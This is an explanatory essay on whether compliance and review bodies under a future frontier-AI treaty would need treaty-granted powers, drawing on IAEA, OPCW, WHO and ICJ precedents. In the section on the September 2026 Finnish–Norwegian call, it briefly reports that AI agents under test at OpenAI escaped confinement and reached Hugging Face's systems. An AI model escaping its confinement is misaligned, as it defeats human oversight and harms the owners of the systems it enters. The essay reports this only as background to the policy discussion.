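# Compliance and review bodies in international AI agreements: where their powers come from and whether their decisions bind

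## What compliance and review bodies do, and which AI agreements exist

Compliance and review bodies are the committees, councils and conferences that states set up under an international agreement to check whether each state is complying and whether the rules need updating. Most large treaties on the environment, weapons and trade have at least one. Governments are now discussing agreements on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time), which would need similar bodies.

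Suppose several states agree on a compute limit, a ceiling on the computation a developer may use to train an AI system. A year later, one of them suspects, from satellite pictures of a data centre or a tip from an employee, that another is letting a company exceed the limit. Someone needs the right to question the other government and a way to find out whether the suspicion is correct. If it is, someone has to decide what happens next. The treaty can give these jobs to an international body or leave them to the states. Lawyers disagree about how explicit the treaty has to be before a body may do any of them, and about whether the states can add the body later.

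### The vocabulary of treaties

A treaty is a written agreement between states that international law governs. It may be called a convention, protocol, charter or pact, but it is binding because the states meant to take on legal duties, whatever its title. If they only meant to announce a common policy, the agreement is a political declaration, and a government that departs from it may face diplomatic consequences but has not broken the law. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 contains most of the rules on making, changing and ending treaties. China has joined the Convention, and the United States, which has not, accepts much of it as customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally.

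Signing a treaty usually does not bind a state. The government first gets any approval its constitution requires, then formally notifies the other states of its consent, which is called ratification. A state, or an organisation such as the European Union, is a party once it has consented and the treaty is in force. Decades can pass between signature and ratification. The United States and China both signed the treaty banning nuclear test explosions in 1996, and neither has ratified it.

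Treaties with many parties usually provide for a regular meeting of all of them, called the conference of the parties, which is normally the treaty's highest organ. The conference can adopt decisions immediately, often by consensus, and states do not ratify them at home. An amendment changes the text of the treaty and normally binds only the parties that accept it. Amendments can be very slow to take effect. In December 2012, the parties to the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, adopted an amendment with emission targets for 2013 to 2020. It entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the target period ended. AI developers release new models every few months, so the parties to an AI agreement would be under heavy pressure to use decisions for changes that other regimes make by amendment.

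### Verification, compliance and review

Verification means gathering and checking evidence about what a party is doing. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do this when they visit a nuclear plant and compare the material they find with the amounts the government declared. A compliance body examines whether a particular party is keeping its obligations. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, a committee of ten parties looks at countries whose figures exceed their limits. A review body considers how the agreement as a whole is working and whether its rules should change, as the parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty do at a conference every five years.

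The distinction has practical consequences for AI. Whether a data centre used more than a given amount of computation is a technical question that engineers can settle if they get access. Whether the excess is a breach is a legal judgement, and governments tend to keep such judgements for themselves. At the IAEA, for example, inspectors report their findings and a 35-state Board of Governors decides. Judging whether the limit was set at the right level is a third task. A state might reasonably trust a body with one of these tasks but not the others.

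Much of the argument about such bodies comes from running together questions that have separate answers:

1. May the body exist? A treaty may set it up, or the parties may try to create it later by a decision.
2. May it act? A committee can exist without any right to demand information from a government, send inspectors, or make a finding that a party is in breach.
3. Do its decisions bind? A binding decision is one that a party has a legal obligation to carry out. Without that obligation, the party may read the body's conclusions and ignore them.

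Article 15 of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change expressly establishes a compliance committee and makes it facilitative, which means it helps parties comply but has no power to punish them. Likewise, in the compute-limit case, a committee might have the right to obtain a government's data-centre records but no power to make that government stop a training run.

What a body may do runs along a scale, and each step asks more of the party under examination.

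| What the body does | What the party has to accept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collects reports | Handing over figures about itself | The UN climate secretariat receives national greenhouse gas inventories |
| Demands answers | Replying by a deadline | Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party has ten days to answer a request for clarification that comes through the Executive Council |
| Inspects | Foreign officials on its territory | IAEA inspectors visit declared nuclear sites |
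| Makes findings | An official conclusion that it is in breach | The IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 |
| Sets out a remedy | A timetable for putting things right | The parties to the Montreal Protocol approve plans of action for countries over their limits |
| Suspends rights | Loss of votes, funds or trading privileges | The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 |

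A regime can have powers further up the scale without having the earlier ones. The ozone committee has no inspectors of its own and can gather information inside a country only when that country invites it, yet the parties can respond to its reports by suspending a country's rights under the protocol. This works partly because outsiders can use trade figures to check some of what a country reports about itself. Training runs leave much less public evidence, so an AI body without access to data centres or company records would probably have little to base a finding on, even if its powers further up the scale were strong.

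### What a state can do where no body exists

If a treaty sets up no compliance or review body, a state that suspects a breach has to judge the matter for itself. A tribunal said roughly this in 1978, in a dispute between the United States and France over air services, when it held that each state establishes its own legal situation towards the others. A court can correct a state's judgement only if both sides accept the court's jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

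Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to respond by suspending or ending the treaty, but only for a material breach. That means either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow, or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. Training far above a compute limit would almost certainly qualify. A late report probably would not. The options then depend on who the parties are:

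- In a treaty between two states, the injured party may suspend or terminate the treaty, in whole or in part.
- In a treaty with more parties, all the others may do so if they agree unanimously. They can cut off the defaulting state alone or end the treaty for everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the defaulting state.
- Any other party may suspend the treaty for itself if one party's breach radically changes everyone's position. The drafters had disarmament treaties in mind. A compute limit looks similar, since each state holds back on the understanding that the others do.

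Article 65 also requires the complaining state to notify the other parties and normally wait at least three months before it acts. A large training run can finish in about three months, but the Convention allows shorter notice in cases of special urgency. If any party objects, the parties must look for a peaceful settlement.

States can also take countermeasures. A countermeasure is an act that would ordinarily violate a duty to another state, such as withholding a benefit due under a separate agreement, but that the law excuses because it responds to that state's earlier breach. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in 2001. The injured state must first call on the other to comply and offer to negotiate. Its response must be proportionate, involve no force, and aim to bring the other state back into compliance. If it is wrong about the earlier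 breach, its response is itself a breach.

Unfriendly measures that violate no legal duty need no such excuse, and governments use them more readily. In November 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Governments can still dispute whether such a measure violates a duty, as China did when it challenged earlier US chip controls at the World Trade Organization in 2022.

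The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, shows the weakness of leaving the parties to judge each other's compliance. Its inspections stopped in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and Russia denied it and made accusations in return. The two sides could meet in a commission set up by the treaty, but no one had the power to settle the facts. Both suspended the treaty in February 2019, and it ended that August. An agreement to limit compute could end the same way. A state that suspends the limit in response to a breach can then train larger systems itself, which restarts the competition it joined the agreement to avoid.

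### Where AI diplomacy stood in early December 2026

The United States and China are home to most frontier AI developers, but they have agreed on little with each other. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official wordings. The names differ because the American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The timing also differs slightly, with the next exchange due "by" November in one text and "in" November in the other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed to a larger gap in that it was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

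Two months later, the channel still seems to have been only a plan. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed setting it up among the aims of the talks before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, along with sharing good practice for testing advanced models. Once set up, the channel would let one government ask the other questions, but nothing in the published wording would oblige the other to answer, and no third party would take part.

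The Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding about military AI, which is known mainly through Bessent's remarks to CNBC. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that the presidents agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should start without a human being. A machine choosing a target on its own in a minor strike would violate the first version but could be consistent with the second. VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, reported that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Unwritten agreements can bind states, though the Vienna Convention's rules do not directly cover them, but a body asked to check compliance with this one would have no text to work from.

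On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement at the United Nations. That summer, AI agents being tested at OpenAI had escaped their confinement and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies for mandatory testing before release and governments for shared reporting of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The Finnish copy lists 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission, and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom,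 France, Japan and India had not signed.

The institution proposed in the September call would have functions high on the scale, if it were ever created. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding, sets up no agency and specifies no thresholds, so governments would have to negotiate all of that.

France, Japan and the United Kingdom did sign the next text, which came out of a meeting that President Macron convened on 9 November. The French presidency (Élysée) published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands published it with the list of signatories, as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The list names nine states and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The inclusion of companies suggests that the text is not a treaty,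 because a company cannot ordinarily be a party to one.

Some of the Paris text is fairly specific. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and developers commit to mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training, but oversight stays with "competent national authorities". The signatories only recognise the value of exploring whether an international cooperation mechanism on incidents would help, and what it might cover. Libnanews (2026) found neither a timetable nor a sanctions regime in the French communiqué, and reported that Japan's prime minister stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the text lacks means of enforcement. That seems right as a description of its legal effect,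 though common formats for evaluation results would help any later body that had to compare different governments' reports.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly used a resolution, not a treaty, to create two standing institutions for AI: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses research, and in September 2026 it published a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control, which WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) mentions. The Dialogue is a forum where all governments can discuss policy, and its next session is due in May 2027.

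Neither the panel nor the Dialogue has authority to examine a state's conduct. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts institutions by function into seven models. The panel fits the scientific consensus-building model, and the Dialogue fits the political consensus-building model. A body that polices a compute limit would fit a different one, the enforcement of standards or restrictions. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, appears to take a similar view. He told the Security Council on 24 November that the panel gives all countries the same evidence and the Dialogue gives each of them a voice, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He said states should be working toward a framework with "credible and independent oversight".

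One binding treaty text on AI exists, the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, but its conference of the parties is a forum for consultation and has no power to inspect AI developers or penalise a state. Several researchers and campaign groups have published drafts of stricter AI treaties, but no government has adopted one.

The most detailed compliance timetable of the season is in an accord that involves only one government. Six technology companies signed the accord, which covers internal controls, with the White House in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of December and aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review its compliance. Other states acquire no rights under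 the accord.

For now, governments act alone when they are worried about an AI system. In June, a US directive required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had bypassed a safeguard. The company could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that the episode raised questions about the evidence behind the order and how anyone could review it. A foreign government with such questions had no international compliance body to take them to.

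Pressure for a more formal agreement grew during the autumn. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). On 1 December, ministers from several EU countries backed work on a global AI safety agreement, according to a Politico report relayed by UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Britain wants to broker one during its 2027 G20 presidency. The American position is the obvious obstacle. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, and *International AI Institutions* describes a longer trend in US policy towards non-binding agreements instead of treaties.

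The most concrete proposal for a treaty comes from Singapore. In September, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards in the country's statement to the General Assembly and cited the IAEA as the model for verification. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the Assembly to open negotiations. The Assembly holds an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December. According to Biometric Update, Singapore's proposal leaves open whether an international body would have its own enforcement powers or the convention would leave implementation to national governments.

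## The case for writing a body's powers into the treaty

The cautious answer to the question Singapore left open is to write the body's powers into the treaty. On this view, the treaty should name the body, list what it may do and specify which of its acts bind the parties. If the parties later want to give the body more powers, they should agree to them in the same formal way.

The argument starts from consent. No world legislature can impose duties on states, so apart from customary law a state owes other states only what it has accepted. States create an international body by treaty, and it has only the powers they gave it, which lawyers call attributed powers. An international inspector who wants to enter a factory therefore has to point to a text that allows it, because the inspector lacks the general authority a government has over its own territory.

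When a body's powers are written into the treaty, a parliament can weigh the inspections and penalties before ratifying it. If a later meeting could add a right to enter data centres, perhaps by a vote that the state lost, the state would be subject to a power its parliament never considered. Governments that fear this can stay out of the treaty, and a compute limit would mean little without the United States and China.

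### The World Health Organization's question about nuclear weapons

The International Court of Justice applied the principle strictly in 1996. In 1993 the World Health Assembly, where the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) meet, had asked the Court for an advisory opinion, a legal answer that carries weight but does not bind. It asked whether, given the effects on health and the environment, a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, including the WHO's constitution.

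The International Court of Justice refused, by eleven votes to three, to answer the WHO's question about the legality of using nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996). The Court's *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) sets out three conditions for a request from a UN specialised agency such as the WHO. The General Assembly must have authorised the agency to ask for an opinion, the question must be a legal one, and it must arise within the scope of the agency's activities. The WHO had authorisation, and the Court considered the question legal even though it was also political, but the request failed the third condition.

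None of the 22 functions listed in the WHO's constitution mentions the legality of anything that endangers health. The Court accepted that the organisation could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons and take measures to protect people from them. But it saw no connection between that work and the law of war, because victims need the same treatment whether or not the attack was lawful.

The Assembly reasonably argued that no health service could cope with a nuclear strike, so prevention is the only useful response, and prevention requires clarity about the law. The Court answered that the WHO could undertake only the kinds of prevention that fall within its listed functions. Otherwise an agency could claim a say over the legality of any weapon that affected its objectives, even though the use of force and disarmament are matters for the UN itself.

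The underlying rule, which the Court called the principle of speciality, is that states give each organisation limited powers for particular common purposes. The Court accepted that organisations may also have implied powers, which their constitutions do not state but their functions require. But it did not think that the WHO's purposes required this one.

The passage on voting may matter more for a compliance body. Some participants argued that the Court should presume the Assembly's resolution valid because it had passed by the required majority. The Court answered that a vote can follow every rule of procedure and still approve something beyond the organisation's powers. An organisation's practice over the years can help show how its members understand its constitution, but the Court found no relevant practice at the WHO and held that one resolution, adopted over opposition, could not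 create it.

So a body that stretches its mandate can lose in court no matter how many members support it. The WHO lost little, though, because the Court answered a similar question the same day from the UN General Assembly, whose mandate covers disarmament. The Court also repeated that each organ must, at least in the first place, determine its own jurisdiction. Disputes about a treaty body's mandate rarely reach a court, so outvoted states usually have to decide whether to cooperate with a body they regard as unlawful.

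### How the nuclear inspectors obtained new powers

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site the IAEA visited regularly. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard agreement under which a state without nuclear weapons accepts IAEA checks on all its nuclear material. But in practice inspectors had mostly checked what governments declared. From 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors reaffirmed that the agency should also check whether declarations were complete. In 1993 the agency's staff, the Secretariat, began a review called Programme 93+2, which was due to produce proposals early in 1995.

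The Secretariat had to work out which new measures the existing agreements already allowed. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997), it divided the measures into two groups in June 1995. Part 1 contained those the Secretariat believed it could introduce under its existing authority, and Part 2 contained those that needed further legal authority, which, in the words of another IAEA statement from the period, "must be sought".

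| | Under existing agreements (Part 1) | With new consent (Part 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Earlier design information for nuclear plants; open sources | Declarations about uranium mines, equipment manufacture and research that uses no nuclear material |
| Access | Unannounced inspections at plants already under safeguards | Any building on a nuclear site, at short notice, and some places beyond it |
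| Environmental samples | Places that inspectors could already enter | Other locations that the IAEA selects |

The Board never formally ruled on where the line fell. It "noted" the Secretariat's intention to go ahead with Part 1, on the understanding that consultations would clarify member states' concerns. Such wording can leave governments unsure what they have agreed to. At a 1995 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Australia's delegate believed that the Board had taken a decision at its meeting that March, while others spoke only of its chairman's conclusions. He proposed that the conference just welcome the "outcome" (United Nations, 1995).

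The Part 1 measures went ahead anyway. By the end of June 1997, inspectors had taken baseline samples at eight uranium enrichment facilities in five states and at 39 hot cells (shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material) in 26 states. They could compare later samples with these to detect undeclared activity.

For Part 2 the Board set up a drafting committee open to all member states, and 61 sent representatives to its early sessions. The committee met four times between July 1996 and April 1997. On 15 May 1997 the Board approved the committee's text, the Model Additional Protocol. It is a template, and the Board's approval bound no state to it. The IAEA's Director General wrote to the states with safeguards agreements, inviting each to conclude its own protocol. A state that declines keeps its older, narrower obligations.

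Almost thirty years later, roughly 140 states have an additional protocol in force. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt are long-standing holdouts. Iran signed one in 2003 and has applied it during two periods but never ratified it. When Iran stopped applying it in February 2021, inspectors lost access that ratification would have guaranteed.

This history supports the case for express powers in one important respect. A state that has ratified the protocol cannot plausibly claim that it never agreed to the inspections, and arguments with such states are about how to apply the text. But the new powers don't apply in some of the places where they would be most useful. A committee drafted the protocol in less than a year, but getting states to consent one at a time has taken decades and is unfinished.

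The Part 1 measures show why old mandates should not be read too narrowly. Agreements drafted in the 1970s allowed swab samples and remote monitoring without any change to the text, because the inspectors already had a right to be in the building. That reasoning covered new methods only where inspectors already had access, and the same limit would probably apply to an AI inspectorate. With a right to check declared data centres, it could adopt better ways of reading their records as engineers developed them, but it would need a separate right of access to search for undeclared ones on the ground.

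### The chemical weapons vote of 2018

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, expanded its work without asking for new consent. Its Fact-Finding Mission in Syria could determine whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. In 2015, the Security Council created a joint OPCW-UN mechanism to name those responsible, but its mandate ended in November 2017. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* reports that Russian vetoes then blocked several Security Council attempts to restart such investigations. Ahmet Üzümcü, the OPCW's Director-General at the time, called the lack of attribution a "major gap".

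Eleven states requested a special session of the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, and the United Kingdom submitted a draft decision. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) shows that the Conference rejected five amendments and adopted the draft on 27 June 2018 by 82 votes to 24. Russia, China, India, Iran, South Africa and Syria were among those who voted against it. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, also counted 26 abstentions, which the report does not list. When consensus fails on a matter of substance, the convention requires two thirds of the members present and voting, and the draft received 77 per cent, excluding abstentions.

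The OPCW's 2018 decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* instructed the organisation's staff to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria by reporting "all information potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons. The Director-General set up the Investigation and Identification Team to do this, and it began work in June 2019.

Russia called the decision unlawful. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018) closely follows the doctrine of attributed powers. It argues that the Conference can act only within the competence the convention gives it, and that no organ of the OPCW had a mandate to attribute responsibility for violations. In Russia's view, adding that function would need an amendment under Article XV, because states cannot be held to commitments they did not accept when they joined.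 Russia also argued that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states, and that attribution is a major element of that power.

The objection is coherent, but amending the treaty instead was not possible in practice. Under Article XV, a single negative vote at an amendment conference defeats an amendment. Either Syria, the state under investigation, or Russia, which had already blocked the alternatives in the Security Council, could have cast that vote.

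The majority set out its legal basis in the preamble to the decision. The Conference may take decisions on any question related to the convention under paragraph 19 of Article VIII. Under paragraph 20, it oversees implementation, acts to promote the convention's object and purpose, and reviews compliance. Reviewing compliance with the convention's ban on using chemical weapons seems to require asking who has used them.

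The preamble also cites a more specific provision, paragraph 26 of Part XI of the convention's Verification Annex, which requires inspectors investigating an alleged use to report anything they collect that might help identify the origin of the weapons. The 2018 decision uses very similar wording. The new team's task was therefore closer to the treaty text than Russia suggested, although a standing team to find culprits still goes beyond what the annex describes.

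No court has ruled on the dispute. The convention allows the Conference or the Executive Council to ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises it, but neither has done so. Under the reasoning in the WHO opinion, the majority seems to have the better case. The legality of nuclear weapons did not affect the WHO's medical work, but the identity of an attacker matters a great deal to an organisation that reviews compliance with a ban. The size of the vote does not strengthen that argument, because the Court held that a majority cannot give an organisation a power it lacks. The vote also cannot show that the parties agreed on how to read the convention, because 24 of them were opposed.

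The team's modest powers also helped the majority. According to its fifth report (OPCW, 2026), the team establishes facts but has no authority to make final findings of non-compliance, which remain with the organisation's political organs. It cannot compel anyone to hand over information and relies on voluntary cooperation. When the Conference later criticised Syria for refusing the team access, it cited a 2013 Security Council resolution as the source of Syria's duty to grant it. The 2018 decision thus gave the OPCW's staff a new task, but no new power to compel a government to cooperate. In 1995, the IAEA's Secretariat had similarly distinguished between what its inspectors could do with the access they had and the further access that states would have to grant.

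The decision made it harder for the OPCW to work by consensus. In November 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 30 against a proposal to curb the new powers. According to The Moscow Times (2018), members were due to vote on the budget for the first time that same day, because Russia and its allies were challenging it. Budgets had usually passed by consensus. Sanders-Zakre (2018), in *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*, reported that the review conference that followed ended without an agreed final document, partly because members disagreed over attribution.

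### The team's findings and Syria's suspension

The team has published five reports. In each, it applied the standard of "reasonable grounds" to believe, which is lower than a criminal court's standard of proof.

| Report | Attack | Whom the team held responsible |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, three attacks in March 2017 | Syrian air force (sarin twice, chlorine once) |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, February 2018 | Syrian air force (chlorine) |
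| January 2023 | Douma, April 2018 | Syrian air force (chlorine) |
| February 2024 | Marea, September 2015 | Islamic State (sulfur mustard) |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | Syrian air force (chlorine) |

The Assad government disputed both the facts and the OPCW team's standing. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018* quotes the Syrian foreign ministry denying the Saraqib attack and referring to the "so-called" team.

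The first report led to a penalty under explicit rules in the convention. Article XII allows the Conference to suspend a party's rights if the party ignores the Executive Council's request to correct a compliance problem and the Council recommends action. In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, declare any other chemical weapons it still had, and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. In October the Director-General reported that Syria had done none of this.

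On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office. The OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) names the two provisions that authorised the suspension. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) notes that the OPCW had never before suspended a member's rights. The vote was 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions, according to OPCW officials cited in an AFP report published by Asharq Al-Awsat.

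Russia, China and Iran also voted against the suspension, although the convention expressly provides for it. The evidence for it came largely from the team that Russia regarded as illegitimate. The express power to penalise did not end the argument, because the power to investigate was still in dispute. Drafters who spell out a treaty's sanctions but leave its fact-finding powers vague are likely to face similar disputes.

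The suspension also ended on looser terms than the Conference had first set. Under the 2021 decision, the Conference would restore Syria's rights once the Director-General reported that all the required measures were complete. Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government opened sites and records to inspectors. In November 2025 the Conference let the Executive Council decide whether to restore the rights, "taking into account any progress made". The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) adds that this creates no precedent.

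The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. The OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances", according to DW. Qatar's draft decision had 66 co-sponsors, according to *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026), from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Yet the measures demanded in 2020 were still incomplete. In *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, Abdulghany counted 19 of the 26 issues that the OPCW's staff had raised as unresolved on 29 June. He also reports that the new authorities have recognised the team's mandate.

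Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for suspending a state's rights until it takes the action needed to conform with its obligations. A member could have objected that Syria had not finished doing so, but none blocked the consensus to lift its suspension. Governments seem to insist on the exact limits of a body's powers mainly when they dislike what it is about to do. That is an argument for clear text, since a compliance body will need its powers most when an important member objects. It also suggests that even with clearer text, some objections about competence would reappear in another form.

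### Two recent clauses that name the body and limit it

Negotiators of recent treaties have tended to establish the body in the treaty text. The International Health Regulations, the WHO's binding rules on the spread of disease, had no standing committee on implementation until the World Health Assembly amended them in June 2024. The new Article 54 bis establishes a committee of all the states parties, which must meet at least once every two years, and a subcommittee to give it technical advice. The committee must be "facilitative and consultative in nature only" and work in a non-adversarial and non-punitive way.

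In January 2022 the United States had proposed a stronger compliance committee, one that could request information from governments and, with a state's consent, gather information on its territory. The final amendments left those powers out. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, so the weaker committee has no authority over it. The amendments came into force for most other states that September.

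Article 55 of the high seas biodiversity agreement, in force since January 2026, establishes an Implementation and Compliance Committee. It too must be facilitative, non-adversarial and non-punitive. The conference of the parties elects the committee's members, who may examine how individual parties are doing as well as problems across the whole agreement, and who report and make recommendations to the conference. The conference is to adopt the committee's procedures at its first meeting, due by January 2027. It will have to decide important matters such as who can bring a case and whether the committee may open one itself, so even an express treaty clause can leave a good deal to a later decision.

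Nobody can seriously dispute that these two committees may exist, but it would be difficult to make either of them stronger. In 2018 the OPCW's majority built on broad language about overseeing implementation and reviewing compliance, but a majority that wanted the health committee to declare a state in breach would have to get around the word "only". A short list of weak powers can restrict a body more than a general mandate would, because opponents can argue that the negotiators considered stronger powers and rejected them.

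### The price of explicit text

Negotiating powers in detail takes time. The UN General Assembly decided in 2015 to develop the high seas agreement. The negotiating conference opened in 2018 and adopted the text in 2023, and the agreement entered into force in 2026. Compliance was only one of many subjects under negotiation, so the committee clause does not explain all of the delay. Still, AI models would change a great deal during a process that long. Supporters of express powers can point to the Additional Protocol, which negotiators drafted in under a year once the discovery in Iraq had convinced them it was needed. An AI incident of similar gravity might have the same effect, though it would be risky to count on one.

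The more serious drawback is that weak powers can become permanent. Where negotiators work by consensus, the most reluctant government has the greatest influence over the wording, and the amendment rules then make that wording hard to change. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a single negative vote blocks an amendment. Giving a body broad powers at the start avoids this problem, but states may then refuse to join, which careful drafting was supposed to prevent.

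A power written into a treaty can also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every party an express right to demand an inspection of another at short notice, and in almost thirty years no party has exercised it. Explicit text helps when a government denies that a body has the authority to act, but it helps much less when governments have other reasons not to use the power.

The nuclear and chemical cases suggest that the need for express text depends on whom the power affects. Both organisations used general treaty wording to give their own staff new tasks, and the work went ahead despite objections. Neither gained a new right to enter a country that way. If an AI agreement had only general language about reviewing compliance, its secretariat could probably compare satellite images with published figures on chip sales, but it would have a much weaker claim to enter a data centre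 and read the training logs.

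## The case for creating a body by decision of the parties

Many lawyers think the conference of the parties to an AI treaty could set up a compliance body even if the treaty had only general language about compliance. The parties made the treaty and remain in charge of it. If they decide after a few years that someone should examine each government's record, they can appoint a committee at their next meeting, without new treaty text or parliamentary ratification.

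The argument works best for a committee that reads reports and gives advice. Suppose the treaty obliges each party to report its largest training runs and makes the conference responsible for reviewing implementation. The full conference could read the reports, question governments and recommend improvements itself. If it asks a committee of fifteen people to do that work between meetings, the parties take on no new obligations. The parliaments that approved the treaty already accepted both the reporting and the review.

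A conference cannot delegate a power it lacks, so this reasoning would let the committee into data centres only if the treaty already allowed it. The parties could grant that access if they all agreed, because together they can change their treaty. But most disputes arise when some party does not agree, and then "the parties" in charge of the treaty are only a majority of them.

### Implied powers and the International Court of Justice

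In September 1948, gunmen in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly asked whether the UN, when one of its agents was harmed, could claim compensation from the responsible state for both its own losses and the victim's. The UN Charter does not mention such claims.

The International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered* (1949) answered yes to both parts. The Court first noted that the members had given the UN both organs and special tasks, and had promised to assist it. The UN could not do its work if 58 or more foreign ministries had to act together every time, so the Court concluded that the members must have meant it to be able to bring its own claims.

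The Court needed a further step to allow the UN to bring claims on behalf of victims. The UN sends people to dangerous places, and the Court thought they could act independently only if they could rely on the UN for protection, since their own governments might be weak or hostile to the mission. The power to claim for them therefore followed from the UN's functions. The Court said that an organisation has the powers that its constitution confers "by necessary implication, as being essential to the performance of its duties".

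Lawyers still disagree about what an implied power must be based on. Judge Green Hackworth, who dissented on claims for victims, thought it must be necessary for exercising a power that the text expressly grants. The majority derived it from the organisation's functions more broadly. Under Hackworth's test, the conference of an AI treaty could probably still create a committee to help it review reports, if the treaty expressly gave the conference that task. It could not create a body whose only basis was a general aim such as keeping AI safe.

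The Court extended this argument in 1962. The UN had sent an emergency force to the Middle East in 1956 and a larger operation to the Congo in 1960. Several members, including France and the Soviet Union, refused to pay their share, and the Soviet government regarded the operations as unlawful. The General Assembly asked the Court whether the costs were expenses of the organisation, which members must pay.

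Defenders of treaty conferences now rely on a presumption from the International Court of Justice's 1962 opinion in *Certain Expenses of the United Nations*. *Certain Expenses* held, by nine votes to five, that the costs of UN peacekeeping in the Congo and the Middle East were expenses of the organisation. It also said that when an organisation takes a step that seems appropriate for one of its stated purposes, the step is presumed to be within its powers. The UN has no procedure for testing the validity of its own acts, and the states that drafted the Charter rejected proposals to give the Court the final say on its interpretation. Each organ therefore judges its own jurisdiction first, and an objecting state has to show that the organ was wrong. The presumption can be overcome, since in 1996 the Court found that the WHO's request for an opinion on the legality of using nuclear weapons fell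 outside the scope of the WHO's activities.

A less famous passage of the 1962 opinion matters more for inspections. The Court accepted that the Assembly could create subsidiary bodies for "investigation, observation and supervision", but added that how it uses them depends on the consent of the states concerned. The Secretary-General had likewise advised that the Assembly could establish the emergency force with the consent of the countries supplying troops, but could not station it in any country without that country's agreement. Egypt agreed in 1956, and the force left after Egypt withdrew its consent in May 1967.

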